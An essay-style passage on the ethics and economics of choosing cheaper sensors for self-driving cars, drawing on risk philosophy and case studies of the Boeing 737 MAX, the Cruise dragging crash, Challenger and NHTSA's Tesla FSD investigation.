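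Suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, close to the American figure. (NHTSA estimates 36,640 for 2025, according to Presidential Prayer Team's *Transportation Department Reports Reduction in Traffic Fatalities in 2025*.) The other numbers below are invented. The number of lives a sensor set saves each year is 40,000 multiplied by the share of all driving it covers and by the proportion of deaths it prevents on those miles.

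| Sensor set | Deaths prevented per mile driven | Share of all miles | Lives saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20% | 30% | 2,400 |
| Costly | 80% | 5% | 1,600 |
| Middle | 40% | 25% | 4,000 |

The cheap set saves 800 more lives a year than the expensive one, even though each car with it is far more dangerous. If these were the only two options, Musk would have a good argument for the cheap set.

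But the middle set saves 1,600 more lives than the cheap one. To defend its cheap set, a company has to show that it beats the best set the company could afford to sell widely, not just a very expensive one. In Tesla's case, lidar at about $8,000 might have put a car out of many buyers' reach in 2016, but a $200 lidar could easily be part of a middle set.

In the Birch example, the car stops for the dummy in 90 runs out of 100 without a $200 lidar and in 97 with it. At those rates, adding the lidar would save lives overall unless the higher price drove more than 7% of Birch's customers to cars with no emergency braking. On a $30,000 car, $200 is less than 1% of the price. If the lidar drew engineers away from the cameras, as Karpathy would expect, and the cameras got worse, the car would stop in fewer than 97 runs. Birch would have to test for this, because its preference for a simple design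 is not evidence that it would happen.

Dropping a sensor puts more safe cars on the road only if the company uses the savings to lower its prices or build more cars. Ash kept its $20 million, so it cannot claim that dropping the lidar let it reach more people.

Market share can also be misleading, because a company does not save lives by winning customers from a safer rival. Suppose that a third of the cheap set's miles, or 10% of all driving, would otherwise have been in cars with the middle set. The cheap set prevents half as many deaths as the middle set would on those miles, so 800 more people die each year. On its other miles, which are 20% of all driving, it saves 1,600 people a year who would have died in ordinary cars. The net saving is 800 lives a year, rather than the 2,400 it would be if all the cheap set's miles had replaced ordinary cars.

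The 20% reduction is uncertain too, and a large market share multiplies any error in it. If drivers trusted the cheap system so much that they stopped watching the road, and deaths over the miles driven with it rose by 5% instead of falling by 20%, 600 more people would die each year. Musk claimed that partial autonomy is safer "when used correctly", but George McGee was not using Autopilot correctly when he looked for his phone. Measured crash rates are needed to tell whether Tesla's system is safer as people actually use it.

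*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the think tank RAND, compared letting companies sell self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of scenarios modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. This was partly because the cars in the model kept improving after their release.

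Kalra and Groves wrote before any company ran a driverless taxi service for the general public. Regulators in several American cities have since let such services operate without waiting for the cars to be nearly perfect, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. It also assumed that the cars were safer than human drivers from the start, so it does not support releasing a system that might be more dangerous than they are.

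It is even less helpful for choosing sensors. A company can improve the software in a car it has already sold, but adding a lidar would rarely be practical. Suppose a company could release the cheap set now or the middle set a year later. The cheap set saves 2,400 people in the first year, while the middle set saves nobody. After two and a half years both have saved the same number, and from then on the middle set saves 1,600 more people a year. Since people keep cars for a decade or more, being first to market is a poor reason to choose worse hardware, unless the delay would be much longer than a year.

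### Whether it matters who bears the risk

So far we have counted every death equally. But the value of a statistical life comes from people who accepted a risk in return for something, like the worker in Viscusi's example who receives the $910. When Ash leaves out its lidar, it keeps the money and the extra risk falls largely on pedestrians.

Viscusi thinks a company should provide the level of safety that its customers would choose if they fully understood the risks. But most of the people a lidar protects on an unlit road aren't customers. A buyer who would pay $200 to protect her children in the back seat may not pay it to protect strangers. A company that gives its customers what they want will therefore spend too little on protecting pedestrians, even by the standards of those who only want to balance costs and benefits.

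It can be acceptable to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers, and if their consent were necessary, everyone would have to stop driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose you to risk, but he allows people to exchange risks. Drivers, for example, accept the danger from each other's cars in return for being able to drive themselves. In his view, it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

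Under Hansson's rule, benefits to other people are not enough to justify putting someone at risk. A pedestrian in Austin who never takes a robotaxi is safer if robotaxis replace more dangerous drivers, so she has no grounds to object to them. But if they are more likely than human drivers to hit someone walking in the dark, she is worse off, however much time and money the passengers save.

The rule is hard to apply because the result depends on what we count as the system. Road traffic as a whole brings her food and would bring her an ambulance, so she benefits from it even if robotaxis make her walk home more dangerous. If that were enough, almost any choice of sensors would pass. It seems more reasonable to ask whether she benefits from the part of the system that the company can change, since food and ambulances could still reach her without camera-only robotaxis.

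Contractualists raise a different objection to adding up lives. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We compare people's objections one at a time, so thousands of small benefits to passengers cannot together outweigh one person's death. Taken literally, this would seem to forbid driving, because some people will certainly die on the roads and each of them loses more than anyone else gains from a quicker journey.

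Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends a form of contractualism, answers this question in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. One saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other protects 999,000 completely and does nothing for the remaining 1,000, who die. If we know in advance which children will die, they can object to the second vaccine. If nobody can know, the second vaccine gives every child a 99.9% chance of complete health, and Frick thinks we may choose it because we can justify it to each child as a good gamble.

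A safer car can pass the same test. If a pedestrian's yearly chance of death falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 60,000, the change benefits her even though the robotaxis will kill some people whom a human driver would not have hit. The company does not treat those people unfairly, because the change was in their interest too before the crash.

But much depends on how finely we divide people into groups. Cameras have trouble detecting pedestrians in dark clothes at night, so a camera-only car might lower the risk for pedestrians in general and raise it for a nurse who walks home along an unlit road after a late shift. The company can know this in advance. She has the same kind of objection as the children whom we know the second vaccine will not protect, although her extra risk is much smaller. The company would need to know how its cars perform for people like her, not just for pedestrians on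 average.

Frick also has to explain why a policy can be wrong even if it is a good gamble for everyone in advance. If researchers seized people at random for fatal medical experiments, the cures might lower everyone's risk of dying. He replies that we must be able to justify each stage of a policy to each person when we carry out that stage. Once the researchers have picked a victim, the experiment is no longer a good gamble for her.

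His reply implies that a self-driving car company owes pedestrians cars that reliably detect when their sensors are degraded, even if stopping in fog inconveniences passengers so much that some return to more dangerous cars. While nobody knows whom a car will hit, the company is imposing a small risk on many people. But once fog has blinded the cameras, the car is imposing a large risk on whoever is in front of it. The company could not justify driving on towards that person by pointing to the lives its cars save elsewhere.

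In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, criticise the reliance on net risk, which compares the harm a fleet causes with the harm human drivers would have caused over the same distance. They argue that a fleet can do well on this measure and still be unacceptable if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people or if its software drives in ways we would call negligent in a human.

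Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 70 of them in vehicles and 30 on foot. After robotaxis arrive, 40 die in vehicles and 40 on foot. The total has fallen by a fifth, but pedestrians are a third more likely to die, and many of them may never ride in a robotaxi. Hansson and Frick would both object on the pedestrians' behalf.

Negligence is a separate problem, because a company can be negligent even if no group is worse off. A surgeon who has saved a hundred lives may not drive home drunk, and killing fewer people than she had saved would be no defense. The same applies to a company that knows of a cheap way to stop its cars from running over pedestrians in the dark and does not use it.

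*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), by the philosopher John Danley, collects Schwartz's figures on the Ford Pinto, which had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million cars, against 7.3 for small cars generally. In 1975 its overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts. Someone who looked only at net risk would have found little wrong with it. In rear-end crashes with fire, however, its rate was 2.74, against 2.24 for comparable cars. That comparison is rough, partly because the average includes the Volkswagen Beetle, whose fuel tank was not at the back. But if Ford could have reduced the danger for a few dollars a car, the Pinto's good record in other crashes did not justify failing to do so.

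Defenders of net risk argue, with good reason, that if a regulator keeps a fleet off the road because it is worse for one group, other people will die in crashes with human drivers, and they didn't consent to that either. But a regulator can usually require the company to fix the problem and let the fleet run. It has to choose between the two groups only if the fix is so expensive that the company would rather withdraw its cars. At lidar's current price, that would be hard to show for a car that sells in large numbers.

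Key's comparison with vaccines also leaves out the people outside the car. A person who takes a vaccine accepts a small risk to herself in exchange for protection, after regulators have examined the trials. A driver who switches on experimental software also puts other road users, such as cyclists, at risk without their consent.

### Testing on public roads

A company that tests an unfinished system can't yet claim to be saving lives, because it is testing the system partly to find out whether it is safe. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, compare such tests to medical research. An engineer at Uber's self-driving unit had described its cars as "a science experiment", and Goedicke and colleagues point out that people who happen to be nearby are part of the experiment. Simulation can't replace these tests entirely, because programmers are unlikely to think of everything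 a car might meet. One of Google's cars, for example, once met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom.

American rules for research on human subjects do not directly cover most road tests, because they apply mainly to federally funded research. Goedicke and colleagues use the principles behind those rules as a moral guide. Under these principles, researchers should get people's informed consent, keep the risks as low as possible and make sure that those who bear the risks also share in the benefits. A company can get consent from a test car's passengers, but not from everyone the car will pass.

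Doctors face a similar difficulty when they study treatments for patients who arrive at hospital unconscious and cannot consent. American rules allow such studies without individual consent if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues suggest that approval by public authorities can play a similar role for road tests, but only if the authorities have the data for an informed decision.

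The comparison is weak in two ways. The emergency rules require that the treatment might benefit the patients in the study, but a pedestrian does not benefit when a test car drives past her. Also, the authority that approves the tests may not represent the people who face the risk. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. That decision concerned a commercial service, but the same problem arises when a state approves tests on a city's streets.

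Goedicke and colleagues argue that because consent is so incomplete, companies owe the public something in return. They propose that companies share detailed information about their test vehicles through a trusted body, with more detail about crashes, near misses and occasions when the system handed over control. If one company's car has trouble with a particular junction, another company's car probably will too, so secrecy makes the second company's tests more dangerous than they need to be. Makers of medical devices already have to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports.

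A company that puts strangers at risk to learn something has a poor claim to withhold any findings that would protect them. Companies will object that they paid to collect the data and that rivals could copy what they have learned. This is a fair objection to handing over everything the cars record, but a much weaker one to reporting dangerous events.

Companies also owe people who live near a test whatever inexpensive precautions are available. The argument for cheap sensors fails almost completely here because it depends on having a large number of cars. Fitting $10,000 of extra sensors to each of 1,000 test cars would cost $10 million, a small expense in developing a self-driving system. Tesla could have its software drive with cameras alone while a lidar stopped the car if it detected a person the cameras had missed.

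Musk might reply that such a system would bring back the "sensor contention" he wants to avoid. The warning could instead go to a trained safety driver, who would decide whether to brake. Every disagreement between the lidar and the cameras would also give Tesla's engineers a case to examine, including some in which the cameras were right.

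## Whether commercial pressure makes safety decisions worse

In the experiments on self-interest and judgment, auditors and sales agents favoured whoever they worked for, but they had little to gain and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Companies that build dangerous machines face much heavier pressure from rivals, the press and their own schedules. Outsiders lack the internal records behind Tesla's decision to drop radar, but investigators have published such records from Boeing, Cruise and NASA, and these let us trace the pressure step by step to a decision.

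### Boeing's race with Airbus

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its small airliner with new engines expected to burn up to 15% less fuel. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on its old one, the 737. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had announced the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, and had commitments for 496 of them. Democratic congressional staff set out this history in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

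Updating a proven aircraft was a reasonable response to a competitor. But the 737 sits low, so engineers had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It activated based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Each plane had two sensors to measure this angle, one on each side of the nose.

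Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that training. Southwest eventually had firm orders for 200 of the planes and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The MAX's chief engineer later told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training had been a design objective.

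That objective influenced what Boeing said about MCAS. In June 2013 employees recorded that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. The same year, an engineer proposed fitting a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the plane's speed independently so that the crew can check the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. This is the clearest case in the report of commercial pressure keeping a redundant safety feature off the plane.

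MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. Ignoring the other saved nothing on parts, because it was already installed, and the version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker used two. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to need redundancy, because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. In a simulator in November 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance was based on a four-second response. Staff found the test result in at least six internal Boeing documents but found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, which did not require Boeing to do so.

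In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS, but Boeing kept the design. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed, and Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change, and the House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the change.

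On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX led MCAS to push the nose down more than twenty times until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Democratic staff who wanted stricter oversight of Boeing wrote the report without Republican colleagues. But regardless of who quotes them, the Southwest contract and the 2013 minutes show that Boeing played down MCAS to save money. The evidence linking competition with Airbus to the single sensor is less direct. The hazard assessment allowed Boeing to use one sensor, and playing down MCAS made the FAA less likely to question that assessment.

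Michael Teal, the chief engineer who approved the 2016 change, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly, or how the test pilot had done in the simulator. Boeing had given him stock options after the MAX's first flight for keeping to the schedule, so he had an incentive to overlook such dangers. But if his account is true, he cannot have decided to accept them for the sake of profit, because he did not know about them.

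### The criminal cases over the 737 MAX

Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737. They accused him of misleading the FAA about the training pilots would need. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that one juror saw the affair as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

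The case against Boeing itself ended without a trial. In 2021 Boeing agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement over a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company offered to plead guilty. A federal judge in Texas rejected that deal in December 2024 because he did not think its terms served the public interest. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, recounts this on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*, the department instead agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and improved its safety procedures, and the judge dismissed the charge on 6 November.

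Some of the families tried to revive the case, but on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that the department had not violated their rights as crime victims. In May the court declined to rehear the matter and said it had no power to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), so the dismissal stands. Civil suits have continued, and in August a jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

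The acquittal does not show that commercial pressure had no effect on the MAX. The prosecutors had to prove that one man intended to deceive the FAA, but pressure can affect safety decisions through many people who each know only some of the facts.

### Cruise and the press

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with critical injuries.

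Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators about the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They found that the company's response began with a legitimate complaint. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the city's fire department had also left it out. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a video that showed what had happened. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, and its executives wrote to one another that they were "under siege" and "drowning".

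Soon after midnight, Cruise staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, which they believed at the time. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car seemed to have driven on with her underneath, and three hours later the company's leaders met and discussed whether to correct the statement. One participant recalled that they decided against it because they would lose credibility by changing what they had already said. Until well into the afternoon, press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped and showing them a video that ended at the impact.

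The employees who briefed regulators that day took a similar approach. In notes from preparing for a meeting with NHTSA, one of them called the car's movement after the crash the "biggest issue candidly". They planned to play the full 45-second video and wait for questions. But the employee sharing it had a poor internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. The regulators did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. NHTSA received a copy of the video the same day, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles received one ten days later. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruptions, noticed the dragging and discussed it with Cruise.

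Cruise's engineers and safety staff also asked that day whether to take the whole fleet off the road until they had corrected the software. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". They had some grounds, because no Cruise car had injured a pedestrian before in more than five million miles. However, any other Cruise car might have done the same to a person lying in front of it. When Cruise recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles in November, it told NHTSA that its new software would have kept the car still.

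Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a "myopic focus" on correcting the story about the Nissan. The correction Cruise's executives were anxious to make was accurate. Pressure on a company's reputation can therefore lead it to mislead people without anyone inventing a lie, because executives busy refuting an unfair accusation may neglect a fair one.

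The lawyers did not find enough evidence to conclude that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. But they had not interviewed the regulators, and Welch (2024) noted in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise had paid for the report. Their harsh criticism of Cruise's leaders is therefore more convincing than their doubts about the company's intent. The Justice Department was already investigating, as Liedtke (2024) reported, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The written report it sent to NHTSA the day after the crash had left out the dragging.

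Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000, a penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission. The total, about $2.1 million, was trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise suffered much more from losing its permit to run cars without drivers in California, which the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended on 24 October 2023. Vogt resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service and moved the remaining work into driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the crash may only have hastened the service's end.

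### How NASA came to accept the danger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch temperature so far. NASA's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

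The usual account of the Challenger disaster is that managers risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. NASA had promised Congress frequent flights and had already postponed this launch several times. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from much the same assumption. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she searched NASA's records for managers who had broken the rules under pressure, and found that the managers had followed them. The commission had been alarmed, for instance, that a manager repeatedly waived a formal launch restriction concerning the O-rings. Vaughan found that NASA's procedures allowed such waivers and that the managers had recorded them in the normal way.

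Vaughan concluded that the danger had grown through a series of ordinary decisions. The designers had intended that no hot gas would reach the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and classified the erosion as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more erosion, the engineers compared it with the amount they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Each safe return seemed to confirm their calculations. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people in an organisation come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal, so the next departure looks small.

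On her account, the managers overruled the engineers that evening because the engineers lacked the kind of evidence NASA always required, not out of indifference. The engineers' charts included only the flights with O-ring damage. Some of these had been cold and one had been as warm as 75 degrees, so temperature did not seem to matter much. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that the rings were damaged on all four of the coldest launches, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

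This account weakens any explanation that depends on bad motives. We judged whether profit was decisive for a carmaker by asking whether it would have chosen differently without the gain, but NASA made no single choice that we could test this way. By January 1986 its managers honestly believed that the joint was safe enough. Such a belief can be more dangerous than greed, because people who know they are gambling may lose their nerve. Replacing the managers would not have helped much. In 2003, under different managers, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. NASA had seen foam come loose on earlier flights and had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The investigators, who drew on Vaughan's work, saw the same pattern as in 1986.

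Vaughan thought that pressure from deadlines and budgets had become so much a part of NASA's culture that people no longer noticed they were making allowances for it. That may explain why the standard for the O-rings was only ever relaxed. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that explanations based on culture hide the use of power. Thiokol's engineers still thought the launch was dangerous when their managers overruled them, and NASA, their customer, wanted to launch. Perrow's objection accounts well for the evening before the launch, but not for the previous five years, when many of the same engineers had agreed that the erosion was acceptable.

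Some of what happened at Boeing fits Vaughan's description. In 2016, after a test flight, an engineer asked whether it was a safety issue that MCAS kept reactivating, and a colleague answered that he didn't think so. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff wrote a draft review in which they found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. But Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had openly discussed the O-ring erosion for years, whereas Boeing kept its simulator result from the FAA and MCAS from the pilots.

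Driving software is especially open to this kind of drift because most of its mistakes have no consequences. Suppose a camera-only car loses sight of the road for half a second in low sun, with nobody in front of it. If this happens a thousand times without a crash, its engineers may start to accept half a second as normal, and then three quarters of a second. They could do this without a financial motive, though one would make them less likely to stop. This is another reason for a board to write down, before testing, how many missed obstacles it will tolerate, so that the limit doesn't change as people get used to the results.

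### When commercial incentives protect the public

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Economists have tried to measure these by tracking a company's share price after a crash or a recall. In an event study, they use the share's usual movement with the market to estimate what its price would have been without the news. They treat the difference between that and the actual price in the days around the announcement as investors' estimate of what the news will cost the company.

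Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), found that an airline lost about 1% of its value on average after a serious accident. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), found that airlines lost about 2% after crashes that were their fault and had no reliable loss after other crashes. Thomas Walker and colleagues, in a 2005 study of crashes since the 1960s, found that the airline lost 2.8% on average and the aircraft's manufacturer lost 0.8%.

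If the market punishes airlines only for crashes they caused, an airline gains by preventing the crashes it can. But the penalty may still be too small. Borenstein and Zimmerman pointed out that shareholders lost much less than an accident cost society. For example, an airline worth $10 billion that loses 2% of its value loses $200 million, but if the crash killed 150 people, the loss of life alone comes to about $2.1 billion at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death. Insurers pay much of the compensation, which reduces the shareholders' losses.

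The evidence on car recalls is more disputed. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), reported that makers of cars and drugs lost far more on the stock market than the recalls cost them, and that their rivals lost value too. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected errors in the car recall data and found little evidence that the recalls had lowered the carmakers' share prices. Brad Barber and Masako Darrough later studied American and Japanese carmakers between 1973 and 1992 and did find losses. Investors probably react to some recalls, but a carmaker could not assume that an ordinary one would lower its share price much.

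Even a large fall in the share price after a recall would give managers conflicting incentives. The fall would come when the company announced the defect, which may have been in its cars for years. A manager who expects investors to react badly therefore has a reason to build safer cars, but also a reason not to look too hard for faults in the cars already sold. Cruise's leaders faced a similar choice on the morning after the crash. They correctly expected that telling reporters about the dragging would set off another round of bad news.

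The 737 MAX shows that an incentive can fail even when the penalty is enormous. The crashes and the grounding of the fleet had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by early 2020, or about $55 million for each person who died. That is nearly four times the government's figure for the value of preventing a death. The total was also between 47 and 95 times what Boeing stood to pay Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training. On those figures alone, avoiding the training was worthwhile for Boeing only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than one or two percentage points. Hardly anyone at Boeing seems to have thought the chance was that high. A penalty deters only people who believe they may have to pay it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would cope, and it had not repeated its analysis when it changed the software.

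A threat to a company's reputation does sometimes lead it to suspend a service. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California could not require this in other states, and a company that thought only about the next month's fares would probably have kept running wherever it was still allowed to.

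Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so the pause put only part of its business at risk. Waymo also acted after a regulator had, as Cruise did in 2023. Three days after California suspended its permit, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless cars in all its markets to "earn public trust", and that no new incident had prompted this. Uber stopped its road tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Each company had more to lose by carrying on than by stopping, but only because an incident had already drawn attention to the danger. Cruise's leaders had rejected the same pause on 3 October, when few people outside the company knew about the dragging.

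Reputation protects people best against dangers the public can see. A robotaxi that drives into a construction site is easy to film, whereas hardly anyone outside Boeing could have known that MCAS relied on one sensor.

### What a list of disasters cannot tell us

Boeing, Cruise and NASA are in this section because things went wrong there. The three cases show how pressure can lead to a bad decision, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because nobody appoints a commission when things go well.

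Suppose that companies run 1,000 projects to develop dangerous machines, that 10 end in disaster, and that investigators find heavy commercial pressure in 8 of those 10. If 800 of the 1,000 projects were under heavy pressure, 1% of them ended in disaster, and so did 1% of the others, so the pressure made no difference. If only 400 were under heavy pressure, 2% of them ended in disaster, compared with a third of 1% of the others, so pressure made disaster six times as likely. Investigators who studied only the 10 disasters could not tell which case was true. Thiokol's engineers made this mistake when they used charts of only the damaged flights to judge the effect of cold.

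Investigators also know the outcome, which can make ordinary practices look like warning signs. Boeing's managers kept a clock in a conference room that counted down to the MAX's milestones. The House Transportation Committee cites it as evidence of schedule pressure, but many successful projects must have had such a clock. In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who replied said that they had perceived undue pressure. Without the same survey at Airbus, we can't tell whether that was unusual.

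Comparing rival companies gives a little evidence about the effect of commercial pressure. Airbus competed with Boeing and also put new engines on an old design, but it has not had a pair of crashes like those of the 737 MAX. Waymo competed with Cruise for passengers in the same city, under the same regulators, without a similar disaster. So competition alone did not produce either disaster. But the rivals differed in many other ways. For example, the A320 sits higher off the ground than the 737, which made the larger engines easier to fit.

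The bias can also work in the other direction, so that a list of famous disasters understates the harm that commercial pressure does in the car industry. Commissions investigate accidents that kill many people at once or attract a lot of publicity. If a carmaker under pressure leaves out a sensor and its cars hit a few more pedestrians each year on unlit roads, the deaths occur one at a time in different places, and nobody may ever connect them with the decision.

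A better study would start with all the companies in an industry, including those that had no accidents. The economist Nancy Rose came close to this in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), which covered 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She found that lower profits tended to be followed by more accidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. This is the best evidence here that financial pressure makes safety worse on average. But Tesla was highly profitable when it removed radar, and Rose's result suggests more about a struggling robotaxi start-up than about a rich company seeking higher profits.

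## What outsiders can check about camera-only driving

To judge how well Tesla's cars detect what is around them, regulators, buyers and pedestrians need evidence about the cars themselves that does not rely on Tesla's claims, and the company's profits do not provide it. The most promising source is a federal investigation, because investigators can demand documents that nobody else can get. Outsiders can also look at crash statistics, which Tesla and Waymo both advertise, and at a few tests in which the testers controlled the weather or the sensors.

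### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA began looking into four crashes in which a Tesla was using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, this is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

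The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists one death and one injury. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reported two injuries, perhaps because the summary also counts two "injury incidents", one of which was probably the fatal crash. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents.

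NHTSA suspects that the software fails to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough, and so fails to warn the driver in time. This alleged defect is separate from the lack of radar, since a car with radar could have it too and a camera-only car that always warned the driver in time would not. The two are connected, though, because Tesla built its degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, and a car with no second kind of sensor has only this software and the driver to fall back on.

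In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Radar is good at detecting vehicles ahead and is not affected by glare, so it might well have helped. It is less clear that it would have saved the pedestrian who died, because the ordinary car radar that Tesla removed was much worse at detecting people than cars.

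The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection. NHTSA records this in the summary that closed the first phase. Tesla told the agency that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would not have changed the other six. Since Tesla had no interest in admitting this, it is among the more reliable things known about the system.

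Nine crashes show that the failure happens, but not how often. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The crashes also do not show how many times the software noticed glare and warned the driver, since a successful warning leaves no crash to report.

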